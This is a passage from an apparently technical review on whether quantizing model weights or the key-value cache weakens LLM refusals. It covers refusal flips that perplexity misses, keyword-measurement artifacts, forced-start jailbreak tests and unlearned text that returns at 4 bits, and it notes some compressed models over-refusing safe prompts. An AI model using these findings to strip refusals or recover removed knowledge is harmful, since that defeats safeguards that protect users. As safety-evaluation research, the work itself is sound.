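Evidence that perplexity is a poor proxy for refusal also comes from compressing a model's key-value cache. While a language model writes, each layer stores a "key" and a "value" vector for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations this cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators quantize it too. This rounds the stored vectors but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

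Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. Unlike shift and churn, it leaves out prompts that move from compliance to refusal. They labelled the replies with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and refusals, which agreed well with human labels in a blind check (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

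With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose only by a factor of 1.03. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a small rise can come from large changes at a few tokens. A factor of 1.03 means that the average loss rose by $\ln 1.03 \approx 0.03$. The same rise would occur if one token in every hundred became twenty times less likely, adding a loss of $\ln 20 \approx 3$ at that token, and nothing else changed. If that token is the "I" of "I cannot", the reply may turn from refusal to help. Perplexity tests also usually run on ordinary text, which contains hardly any refusals.

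Mistral-7B is the clearest case of silent failure among the eleven models, because an operator who relied on perplexity would have approved its cache. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already grown about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so no one would have deployed it. The same operator would have rejected Llama-3.1-8B's 3-bit cache because perplexity rose to 31, even though only 1.7% of the model's refusals flipped.

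The models also failed at different bit widths. Gemma-2-9B lost under 1% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. A 24B Mistral model was safe at 4 bits, where the 7B one was not, but size gave no protection at 2 bits, where Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals. Compression to 2 bits can also make a model refuse more safe prompts. Yi-1.5-9B flipped 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe prompts while its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, so it had largely stopped distinguishing between the two.

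Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, make a similar distinction for quantization in general. In the milder failure, the model's computation keeps its pattern but loses precision. In the severe failure, which they associate with 2 bits, the computation breaks down. Results at 2 bits are therefore a poor guide to what happens at 4 bits.

The cache results also extend beyond simulated rounding. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with an FP8 cache in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The coarser of two FP8 variants turned 30.3% of the model's refusals into compliance and the finer one 7.1%, compared with 0.2% for an evenly spaced 8-bit grid. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent, which leaves fewer to separate nearby values.

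### Outlier channels and the refusals between grid points

One model fails at 6 bits and another only at 2. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to "outlier" channels, the few positions in the key and value vectors whose numbers range much more widely than the rest. If all channels share one quantization grid, the widest channel sets the step size. Suppose it spans 30 units and a channel that carries refusal spans only 2. A 4-bit grid has 15 steps, so each step is 2 units long, and every number in the refusal channel is rounded to one of one or two values. With its own grid, that channel would have steps of about 0.13 units.

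They derive how much the squared error in the refusal channels falls when each channel gets its own grid:

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

$R$ is the range of the widest channel and $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the mean squared range of the refusal channels. In the example this comes to $1 - 4/900$, or 99.6%. If the outlier channels carry refusal, the two ranges are about equal and using separate grids doesn't help.

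To test the idea, Xu and colleagues rounded only the most sensitive layer of each model, once with a shared grid and once with separate ones. Separate grids prevented all of the refusal flips in Gemma-2-9B, 77% in Mistral-7B, 54.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 50% in Yi-1.5-9B. This supports the first half of the explanation, though the Gemma figure comes from few cases, since the shared grid flipped only 5.4% of that model's refusals.

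The second half has less support. None of the eleven models was below 50%, so none is a clear example of refusal carried mainly by outliers. It is also unclear why such a model should fail early, because the shared grid already represents outlier channels finely relative to their range. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper, argues that post-training rather than architecture determines whether refusal sits in a few channels or many, which could explain why models of similar size and design behave so differently.

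The cache experiments show that refusal can fail before perplexity worsens, but it is uncertain how much of this carries over to quantized weights, such as those in a 4-bit model. Rounding a weight matrix introduces a fixed error, whereas the error in a cache depends on the conversation and affects every later token that attends to it.

### Lost refusals and reworded ones

The largest drops in Kadadekar's table come from a program that searches replies for about 15 refusal patterns. The drops are smaller when measured by the language-model judge. Banterhearts reports that the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B had a refusal rate of 25.5% by pattern search and 55.7% by the judge, so the drop is 68 points by the first measure and 44 by the second. For the GPTQ copy of Phi-2, the rates were 3.2% and 41.9%.

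A search like this can report a loss where nothing but the wording has changed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the measured refusal rate as

$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the instrument catches and $c$ the share of other replies that it correctly passes over. Say a model and its copy both refuse 90% of harmful prompts, and the search never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If it catches 95% of the original's refusals but 65% of the copy's, the measured rate falls from 85.5% to 58.5%. That is a loss of 27 points with no change in behaviour. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the commonest opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, which are good conditions for a fixed list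 of patterns to miss more. Part of the link between unstable wording and "lost" refusals may come from the measuring method itself.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found that refusals counted by keyword can fall under compression while those counted by a trained classifier hold steady. After a long stretch of filler text, they discarded most of the entries in Qwen2.5-3B's key-value cache and gave the model 200 harmful prompts. Keyword refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, while accuracy on mathematics questions stayed at 50%. By Kadadekar's thresholds this would be a hidden-danger row. But the classifier found refusals in 99.0% of replies before compression and 99.5% after. On the 56 replies where the two methods disagreed, a human annotator agreed with the classifier 53 times, mostly because the model had declined without using a stock phrase.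 In a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword rate fell by 57 points while the classifier's rate stayed at 100%.

The objection doesn't refute Kadadekar's result, since changes of 51 and 57 points remain when a model judges the replies. It is a stronger objection to the Mistral-7B rows. The pattern search and the judge disagreed by 65 points about that model's refusals even at Q4_K_M, so a pattern-matched drop of 12 or 16 points is weak evidence that it refuses less. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a second judge moved none of the ten rows into a different category, but a new judge could hardly have changed the categories if they depend on the pattern-matched drop.

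Human labels give a smaller estimate of the drop in refusals. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models, each with fewer than two billion parameters, on 520 harmful requests at 16 bits, 8 bits and 4 bits (NF4). Two annotators labelled 100 replies, and the researchers used those labels to correct the automatic scores for the rest. At 4 bits, the refusal rate measured by an improved keyword search fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points. About 2.6 of those points were new harmful compliance, 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor helped, and 1.1 were refusals that the search missed.

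So rounding does make these small models refuse less often, though the corrected estimate assumes that human verdicts don't depend on precision within groups of replies that were scored alike automatically. The sample is too small to test this assumption: the estimated shift in harmful compliance within groups is 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from -23 to 31. The effect also differs greatly between models. By the improved search, the share of harmful requests that SmolLM2-1.7B answered without refusing rose by 18.5 points at 4 bits.

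SmolLM2-1.7B also shows that whether quality held can depend on how it is scored. On a test of telling correct answers from invented ones, its 4-bit copy gained 9.8 points under one standard scoring rule, gained 0.8 under a second and lost 13.6 under a third. Depending on the rule, the same copy could count as a hidden danger, because its quality seems intact, or as an ordinary failure, because its quality visibly drops.

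Kadadekar scored one reply per prompt, and small technical details can change a single reply. When Abbas and colleagues reordered the prompts that Gemma-3-1B processed together at 8 bits, 50 of 520 refusal labels changed, compared with 7 at 16 bits. NF4 didn't show this sensitivity to order in their multiple-choice tests. Such changes can obscure small differences, but they go in both directions and would not produce a 50-point drop in the refusal rate.

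### Single builds, small models and different software

Banterhearts estimates that the audit can reliably detect changes in safety rates of 18.3 points or more. Only five of the nine hidden-danger rows show a change that large, and all five are copies of models with about three billion weights or fewer. The changes in refusal are whole multiples of 1/220, so the rate apparently pools the audit's 100 direct requests with its 120 jailbreak prompts. Mistral-7B's 12.3-point drop would then be a net loss of 27 refusals. For 7-billion-weight models, the audit gives reason to test refusal directly, but it doesn't establish that refusal collapses.

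Each AWQ or GPTQ figure also comes from a single build, and there are signs that something besides rounding changed between the original model and its quantized copy. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points on BERTScore and 27.3 on ROUGE-L. Banterhearts attributes the gains to the copy's compliance, arguing that detailed harmful answers score higher than short refusals. But Kadadekar computed those scores on summaries, questions and similar tasks, where a model has little reason to refuse, and rounding rarely improves a model's summaries that much.

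A more ordinary explanation may be the software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and built the other copies with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. If the AWQ and GPTQ copies received prompts in a different chat format from the baseline, or without the same system prompt, both the quality scores and the refusals could change. Running the baseline and the copies in the same program with identical prompts would test this conjecture.

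Other audits leave it unclear whether the methods themselves cause the safety losses. The literature review by Abbas and colleagues lists Kadadekar's study and *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) among those in which safety losses depend on the model and partly on the quantization method. But Prasad and Pal found standard 4-bit quantization close to neutral for most of their models.

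Two audits have together tested four kinds of 4-bit compression on Llama-3.2-1B, measuring refusals by keyword or pattern search. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate fell by 68 points with GPTQ, 62 with AWQ and about 3 with Q4_K_M. In the audit by Abbas and colleagues, it fell by 0.4 points with NF4. The audits used different prompts and software, but the number of bits alone can't explain such a wide spread.

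## Whether the size or the pattern of the rounding error decides the change

Such a wide spread among 4-bit copies of one model suggests a third view, that 4-bit compression has no general effect on safety. Each build has a different rounding error, which may make the model more likely to refuse, more likely to comply, or neither. Auditors who test different builds of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the build tested.

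The rival account is that the size of the rounding error determines the change in behaviour. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in quantized models, gives a clear version of this account, in which the number of bits sets the size of the error, the error is not specific to any behaviour, and the first behaviours to change are those where the margin between possible responses is narrow. If so, two errors of equal size should affect refusal about equally, even when one of them does not come from rounding.

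Two experiments from November 2026 tested whether the size or the pattern of the rounding error decides the change in behaviour. The change is hard to measure reliably because a model's replies vary a good deal even when its weights stay the same.

### How much changes when nothing important does

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, used "flips" to mean answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, while a compressed model's accuracy stays about the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, counted flips in public test records. Across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its baseline, the median rate of flips was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

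The reward models used in RLHF behave the same way. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, rounded a reward model's billion weights to NF4 and found that 119 of its 2,985 preferences changed. Its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points, because 60 of the changes were for the worse and 59 for the better.

Churn also limits how small a shift an audit can detect. If each changed label is equally likely to go either way, a churn of $c$ over $n$ prompts gives the shift a standard deviation of

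$$\sqrt{c/n}$$

With 10% churn and 562 prompts, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point shift could easily be chance, but a six-point shift probably reflects a real change. Singh uses the same quantity to calculate how many prompts are needed to show that two models differ by less than a margin $m$. At the usual error rates, and if the true difference is zero, this takes about $6.2\,c/m^2$ prompts, where $c$ is the churn. At 18% churn, that is roughly 450 prompts for a margin of 5 points and 2,800 for a margin of 2. Most safety audits use a few hundred prompts, which is enough to rule out large shifts but not small ones.

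Much of the churn comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the top-ranked token, so a tiny numerical difference can change which token it picks. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the reply can change too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in bf16 and FP16, two 16-bit formats, and got different outputs on 49 to 100% of prompts. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, diverged on 59 of 100 maths problems. At the measured step, the median gap between its top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly tied. On matched problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

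Du and colleagues found near-ties, with a gap below 0.001, at about 1% of steps. If that chance were independent at each step, a 128-token reply would contain at least one near-tie about 72% of the time. The resulting difference is often harmless. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs, only 26% were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same pass-or-fail result. On maths problems, however, 19% of answers switched between right and wrong.

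Numerical differences of this kind arise even within one format, because computers round after every addition and so the order of a long sum affects its result. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a server gives different replies to the same prompt mainly because this order depends on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results from greedy decoding also vary with the type and number of graphics cards, though hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

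Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, set these sources beside quantization itself. They used two models from Cloudflare that choose one option from a fixed list, and counted how many of the same 2,400 decisions changed when they altered one thing at a time. (NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format from Nvidia, used here for weights and activations alike. A kernel is the low-level routine that carries out an operation.)

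| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B model | Decisions changed, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, at bf16 / FP8 / NVFP4 | 0 / 5 / 20 | 4 / 0 / 22 |
| Changing the engine at bf16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| A different kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantizing to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| Quantizing to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| Quantizing to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
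| Quantizing to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

Q8_0 changes barely more decisions than the noisiest restart, while the 4-bit builds change about four to seven times as many as that restart. As Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted, FP8 was no worse than a restart. They also expected a change of engine to matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization, but it mattered less.

4-bit rounding causes churn clearly above the noise, but it need not cause a net shift. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the larger model's Q4_K_M build changed 1,000 decisions, of which 436 became worse and 430 better. These models don't write replies or refuse anything, and all the runs used one machine, so the exact noise floor won't carry over to a chat model. Rounding has many more chances to change a token in a chat reply.

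### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya avoided most of this noise by running each comparison in one program on one computer. In the two models he checked, regenerating 100 replies from the same weights gave identical text every time. He studied three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and compared the original's reply with the copy's on every prompt. The main 4-bit copy used plain round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights. He fixed his main tests before collecting their data, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

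In the forced-start setting, the reply to each of 562 harmful requests began with eight compliant tokens taken from an abliterated copy of the same model. This tests how readily a model keeps helping once it has begun. In the free-start setting, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts of the kind people share online and chose its own opening. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

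The 8-bit copies served as a baseline for churn, the share of prompts on which the judge's label changed. They gave almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals, but only 7 to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' word for word. Churn was 3 to 10%. None of the three shifts was larger than 1.2 points, and every interval included zero. At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, to between 8 and 18.5%. Sampling alone produces about as much, since two runs of the unrounded Llama at ordinary temperature disagreed on 18.9% of prompts.

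Two of the 4-bit copies nevertheless behaved differently from their originals. With a forced start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, a rise of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Where the judge labelled the two responses differently, the copy's was the harmful one 68 times and the original's 33 times.

The rise measured from human labels is 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya, the only annotator, labelled every pair on which the judge's two verdicts differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 represents about 16 pairs, so changing one label among them moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The human labels are therefore good evidence that there was a rise, but poor evidence of its size. Most replies hit the 128-token limit, but the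 rise remained when the limit was tripled on 150 prompts.

Llama-3.2-3B went the other way. In the free start, its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10.3 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0), from 45.0% in the original to 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in jailbreak style, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. This 5.7-point rise comes from an unplanned test and is less certain than the drop in compliance.

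Llama's shift appeared only with jailbreak prompts and Qwen2.5-3B's only with forced starts, so an audit that used just one of these settings would have missed one of the shifts.

Kaya counts Qwen3-4B as unchanged, but it may have changed slightly. The 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original on a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts. On the 400 held-out prompts it complied 3.8 points more often, a difference that was not significant after correction. It also refused harmless jailbreak-style requests 8.6 points less often. A small shift towards compliance fits all three results better than no shift.

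General damage to the model, measured by lost likelihood, doesn't explain these results. Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models but had the largest shift. MXFP4 lost more likelihood than any other sound build in every model, yet Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour barely changed under it (-0.7 points).

### Errors of equal size in other arrangements

*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared quantization with artificial errors of the same size and found that size alone did not determine the damage to general ability, as measured by a word-prediction test. In BLOOM models, the artificial errors did about as much damage as 8-bit rounding of weights and activations, but in LLaMA models they did far more. Errors that grew with the size of the value they disturbed did the least harm, while errors concentrated on small values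 almost destroyed the models' performance.

Kaya applied the idea to refusal, with what he calls matched perturbations. For each weight matrix he took the real rounding error $E$ and built unrounded 16-bit models of the form

$$W + aE$$

With $a = 1$ this reproduces the 4-bit copy. With $a = -1$ it gives a mirror image, in which every weight moves just as far in the opposite direction. If only size mattered, the mirror image would shift behaviour the same way as the real error. He also shuffled the errors within each row and group of 64 weights, so each group kept the same values in different places. In a separate test, he replaced the errors with Gaussian noise scaled to match their size in each row.

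The table gives the resulting shifts in harmful replies, in percentage points, and the loss of likelihood in nats (natural-log units) per token.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Likelihood lost | Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Likelihood lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | 0.144 | -10.3 | 0.038 |
| Same error in 16-bit weights | +4.8 | 0.144 | -10.7 | 0.038 |
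| Mirror | -3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | 0.155 to 0.180 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | 0.138 to 0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | 0.033 | -5.8 | 0.005 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | 0.855 | -17.8 | 0.224 |

In both models the mirror reversed the sign of the shift. Neither reversal is significant alone, but each mirror differs clearly from the real build. The shift changed almost in proportion to $a$, by +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and -7.2 in Llama. The random errors produced average shifts of +0.4 and -1.1 points, respectively. A model that simply became more compliant, or simply less, under any disturbance to its weights would not behave like this.

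The half-size Llama build shows why a likelihood check can miss such a shift. It complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreak prompts, while its likelihood loss of 0.005 nats corresponds to a rise in perplexity of only 0.5%. Halving the error roughly halves the shift, but it cuts the likelihood loss to a quarter or less. Likelihood also falls whichever way the weights move, as the mirror builds show, so it contains no information about the direction of the change. (The half-size build is an experiment and not a format anyone ships. The same blindness does occur in practice, as in the Mistral-7B cache that lost 15% of its refusals in the tests by Xu and colleagues.)

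Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error. The mirror and scaled builds support this in the sense that the exact pattern of the error decides the direction of the shift. It is less clear that rounding errors as a class differ from random ones. The six random builds of Llama ranged from -7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The real shift of -10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could have come from the same distribution by chance. Qwen2.5-3B's shift stands out more, at nearly three standard deviations, but six builds is a small sample for either model.

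Llama may also become slightly more likely to refuse when perturbed. Shuffled errors moved it by -4.8 points on average, and Gaussian errors by +2.5. Shuffling within a group preserves the group's average error, which Gaussian noise does not, so something coarser than the position of each individual error may matter, but three draws of each kind are only weak evidence. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift doesn't depend on the sign of the error. In his data, only that part of the shift could still be explained by the size of the error.

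Real quantizers produce other patterns of rounding error. AWQ reproduced the Qwen2.5-3B shift (+4.8 points) but not the Llama one (+1.0). GPTQ moved Llama by -5.2 points, and Kaya excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen because it was broken. MXFP4 moved Llama by -16.0 points, although its error is almost at right angles to the round-to-nearest error.

Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly (-1.2 and +2.5 points), though it changed the label on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Q4_K_M and round-to-nearest with groups of 32 both use 5 bits per weight, but the round-to-nearest build did shift Qwen2.5-3B, by 4.1 points.

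The same tool can produce different patterns of rounding error, because AWQ and GPTQ depend on the sample text they run through the model. Singh built GPTQ and AWQ copies from five different samples of text and compared their accuracy in eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, changing only the sample reversed which tool was more accurate. Singh didn't measure refusal, but the result of a refusal audit of one GPTQ file could also depend on the sample used to make it.

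### A preference for pandas

The second experiment concerns a trait that a model acquired through fine-tuning. In subliminal learning, one model acquires a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, told a teacher model, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to love pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then used LoRA to train two students on 7,500 of these sequences, which never mention pandas. Two control students learned from a teacher that was not told to love pandas.

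Across 50 questions about their favourite animal, the students gave "panda" an average probability of 53 and 56%, against about 17% for the controls. To compare precisions, Masud and Shefa subtract the controls' probability from the student's and divide by the same gap at 16 bits:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{control}}}{P_{\text{student}}^{\,16} - P_{\text{control}}^{\,16}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means that rounding left the strength of the preference unchanged. At 8 bits, $R$ stayed between 1.03 and 1.10. At 4 bits, two methods that need no sample text, NF4 and HQQ (half-quadratic quantization), rounded the same layers with the same group size, and their rounding errors differed in size by about 4%. HQQ raised one student's panda probability from 53.1% to 60.9%, and NF4 lowered it to 27.9%, while the controls stayed near 17%.

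They then rearranged the HQQ error, as Kaya had done with his. They also repeated the tests on students that had learned the preference from ordinary text about pandas. They stopped that training once the preference was about as strong as in the other students. Each cell of the table gives $R$ for two students with different training seeds.

| 4-bit error | Students trained on numbers | Students trained on panda text |
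|---|---|---|
| HQQ, output layer left unrounded | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.99, 1.02 |
| NF4, output layer left unrounded | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 |
| HQQ, all layers | 1.33, 1.40 | 1.16, 1.19 |
| The same error, mirrored | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.93, 1.11 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.26, 0.22 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Shuffle 3 | 1.52, 1.58 | 1.02, 0.92 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.82 |

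Shuffling the rounding error left the number-trained preference at between 0.22 and 1.58 times its original strength, a range that includes the results from both real quantizers. The two students mostly changed together under the same arrangement, so the result doesn't depend on one training run. Gaussian noise of the same size weakened the preference in all three draws, by 1 to 22 points. An auditor who knew only the size of the error could not have predicted whether the preference would weaken or strengthen.

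$R$ varied less for the text-trained students than for the others. Under the actual quantizers, its range was about five times narrower. Across the six arrangements of the all-layer HQQ error (unchanged, mirrored and four shuffles), the text-trained students' $R$ ran from 0.64 to 1.19, a range about two and a half times narrower than for the others. The training method may not be the cause. The text-trained students reached the target after 9 steps, while the others trained for 342, and the two groups' weights moved by different amounts. Masud and Shefa note that they cannot separate these explanations.

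Developers train refusal on many examples that state the behaviour openly, which is closer to training on the panda text than on the numbers. If the comparison holds, the fourfold gap between HQQ and NF4 exaggerates how differently two 4-bit builds would affect refusal. Llama's drop from 45.0% to 34.8%, which leaves 0.77 of its former compliance, falls within the range of the text-trained students. The panda experiment covers one harmless preference in one model, so it is better evidence that the pattern of an error can matter than of how much it usually does.

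### Internal probes as evidence of behaviour

It would be convenient if measurements of a model's activations could replace tests of its replies. Both experiments suggest that they can't.

Masud and Shefa found that rounding preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning delta. The activation direction that training installed also survived HQQ and Gaussian noise, keeping a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 and at least 93% of its strength. Yet HQQ raised the panda probability by up to 16 points, and the noise lowered it by up to 22. They didn't report the direction for NF4, which would have been the most informative case because the preference nearly disappeared there.

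A model can keep its refusal direction and still refuse less often. The direction is the difference between two average activations, so if rounding added the same vector to every activation, that vector would cancel out and the direction would stay the same. But the added vector could still move every prompt towards the compliant side. Kadadekar found a similarity of 0.97 or more even in copies that had lost many refusals. A similarity that high shows that the direction is preserved, but not where a given prompt falls along it.

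Kaya measured that position directly by projecting each prompt's activation just before the reply onto the original refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit error lowered the projection by 0.80 and the mirror raised it by 0.13, as one would expect if a lower projection meant less refusal. But one Gaussian build lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, without a significant rise in compliance. In the free start, the 4-bit copy's projection fell further, by 1.42, but its behaviour didn't change.

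Llama fits the prediction a little better. Across 14 builds, its projection and compliance had a correlation of -0.54, which is in the predicted direction. Yet the double-size error reduced compliance most and moved the projection in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

Probes are still useful for checking whether a model recognises dangerous requests, though finding out whether it refuses them requires testing its replies. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on an original model to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B changed their accuracy score (AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) by less than half a point, while one round of refusal training lowered it by 8.1 points. Together with the danger-recognition results of Prosvirnin and colleagues, this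 is decent evidence that 4-bit models still recognise dangerous requests.

### How far this reconciles the audits

The third view fits the reassuring audits easily. Prasad and Pal found that attack success at INT4 stayed level or fell in seven of nine models. If each build's error were equally likely to raise or lower attack success, it would fall in at least seven of nine models about 9% of the time, and the probability is higher if models with no change are included, as they were here. Their result could therefore occur whether or not INT4 generally tends to preserve safety.

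Kadadekar's results are harder to explain by errors that point in arbitrary directions. At least nine of his eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies refused less than their originals. If each copy were equally likely to refuse more or less, nine or more would refuse less only 3% of the time, though copies of the same model may not be independent, which would make the pattern somewhat less surprising. The losses are also too large. None of the six random errors moved Kaya's Llama by more than 7.3 points, while several of Kadadekar's copies lost more than 20 points of refusal and one lost 68. Smaller models may be more sensitive, but arbitrary errors should then have produced some large gains in refusal as well.

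Kadadekar and Kaya can be compared directly on Llama-3.2-3B, which both quantized with AWQ and GPTQ. In Kadadekar's audit, both copies refused more than 20 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's, AWQ left compliance with jailbreaks almost unchanged and GPTQ reduced it. Different sample text and implementations would give the two pairs of files different rounding errors, as the third view proposes. But the audits also used different prompts, software and scoring, and searching for refusal phrases can exaggerate a loss. Because nearly all the safety changes in Kadadekar's files are losses, a shared cause in how he built, ran or scored them seems more likely than a series of rounding errors that happened to reduce safety.

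The Q4_K_M results seem too consistent for the effect of rounding error to be random. Kadadekar tested six such builds and Kaya two, covering seven models in total, and none changed refusal or compliance by as much as 3 points when a language model judged the replies. If every 4-bit error were a random draw with the spread seen in Llama, at least one or two of the eight builds should have changed more. Some rounding methods may therefore reliably affect refusal less than others with the same number of bits, though Kaya found no measurement that predicts which builds will shift.

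## Whether rounding wipes out the changes made by safety training

Rounding would weaken refusal in almost every model if it undid the safety training. Developers train models to refuse late in the process, through small changes to weights that already hold most of what the model knows. The argument is that if those changes are smaller than a rounding step, compression returns the model to its state before safety training and leaves its general abilities alone. That would explain why the losses in Kadadekar's audit were lopsided and why they did not show up in the quality scores.

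*DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a report from a team at Tencent, gives a simple example. Fine-tuning moves a weight from 5.0 to 5.3. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5.0, with a squared error of 0.09. A rounding tool would have to store 6.0 to keep any trace of the fine-tuning, but the squared error would then be 0.49, so a tool that minimises error will choose 5.0.

### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

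The best-known evidence comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular texts from a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, started with models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Their two basic unlearning methods were gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats that text as the rejected reply in preference training. Both can ruin a model, so researchers usually add a loss term to protect its other knowledge, either by training on text the model should keep or by penalising departures from the original model's predictions.

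With such a term, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. The table gives some of the results for the novels. Recall measures how closely the model continues a passage from the novels, and kept knowledge measures how well it answers questions about related material it was supposed to keep.

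| Model | Recall, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Kept knowledge, 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |
| NPO, training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |

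Three of the four unlearned models scored close to the 4-bit original on both measures. Two of them also regained related knowledge that the unlearning had damaged, which looks much more like a return to an earlier state than random harm. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small updates. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, about a tenth of the normal rate for training a language model, so the weights hardly move. If a weight's old and new values lie in the same rounding interval, both round to the same stored value. When that happens to nearly every weight, the compressed unlearned model is almost identical to the compressed original. An 8-bit interval is a sixteenth as wide, so 8-bit rounding would preserve more of the changes. In their example, where the largest weight is 200,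 an update has to exceed 12.5 to register at 4 bits but only 0.78 at 8 bits.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the overlap in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that had unlearned the news articles. Unlearning had changed its weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them exactly as they were. When each weight matrix had its own 4-bit grid, 99.94% of the weights had the same stored value before and after unlearning.

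At 8 bits, however, the two compressed models still shared 99.00% of their stored values, and Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of the same unlearning method, on the same articles, survives 8-bit rounding. Two compressed models can therefore be 99% identical and still differ in whether they have forgotten the text.

### What rounding does to an update smaller than a step

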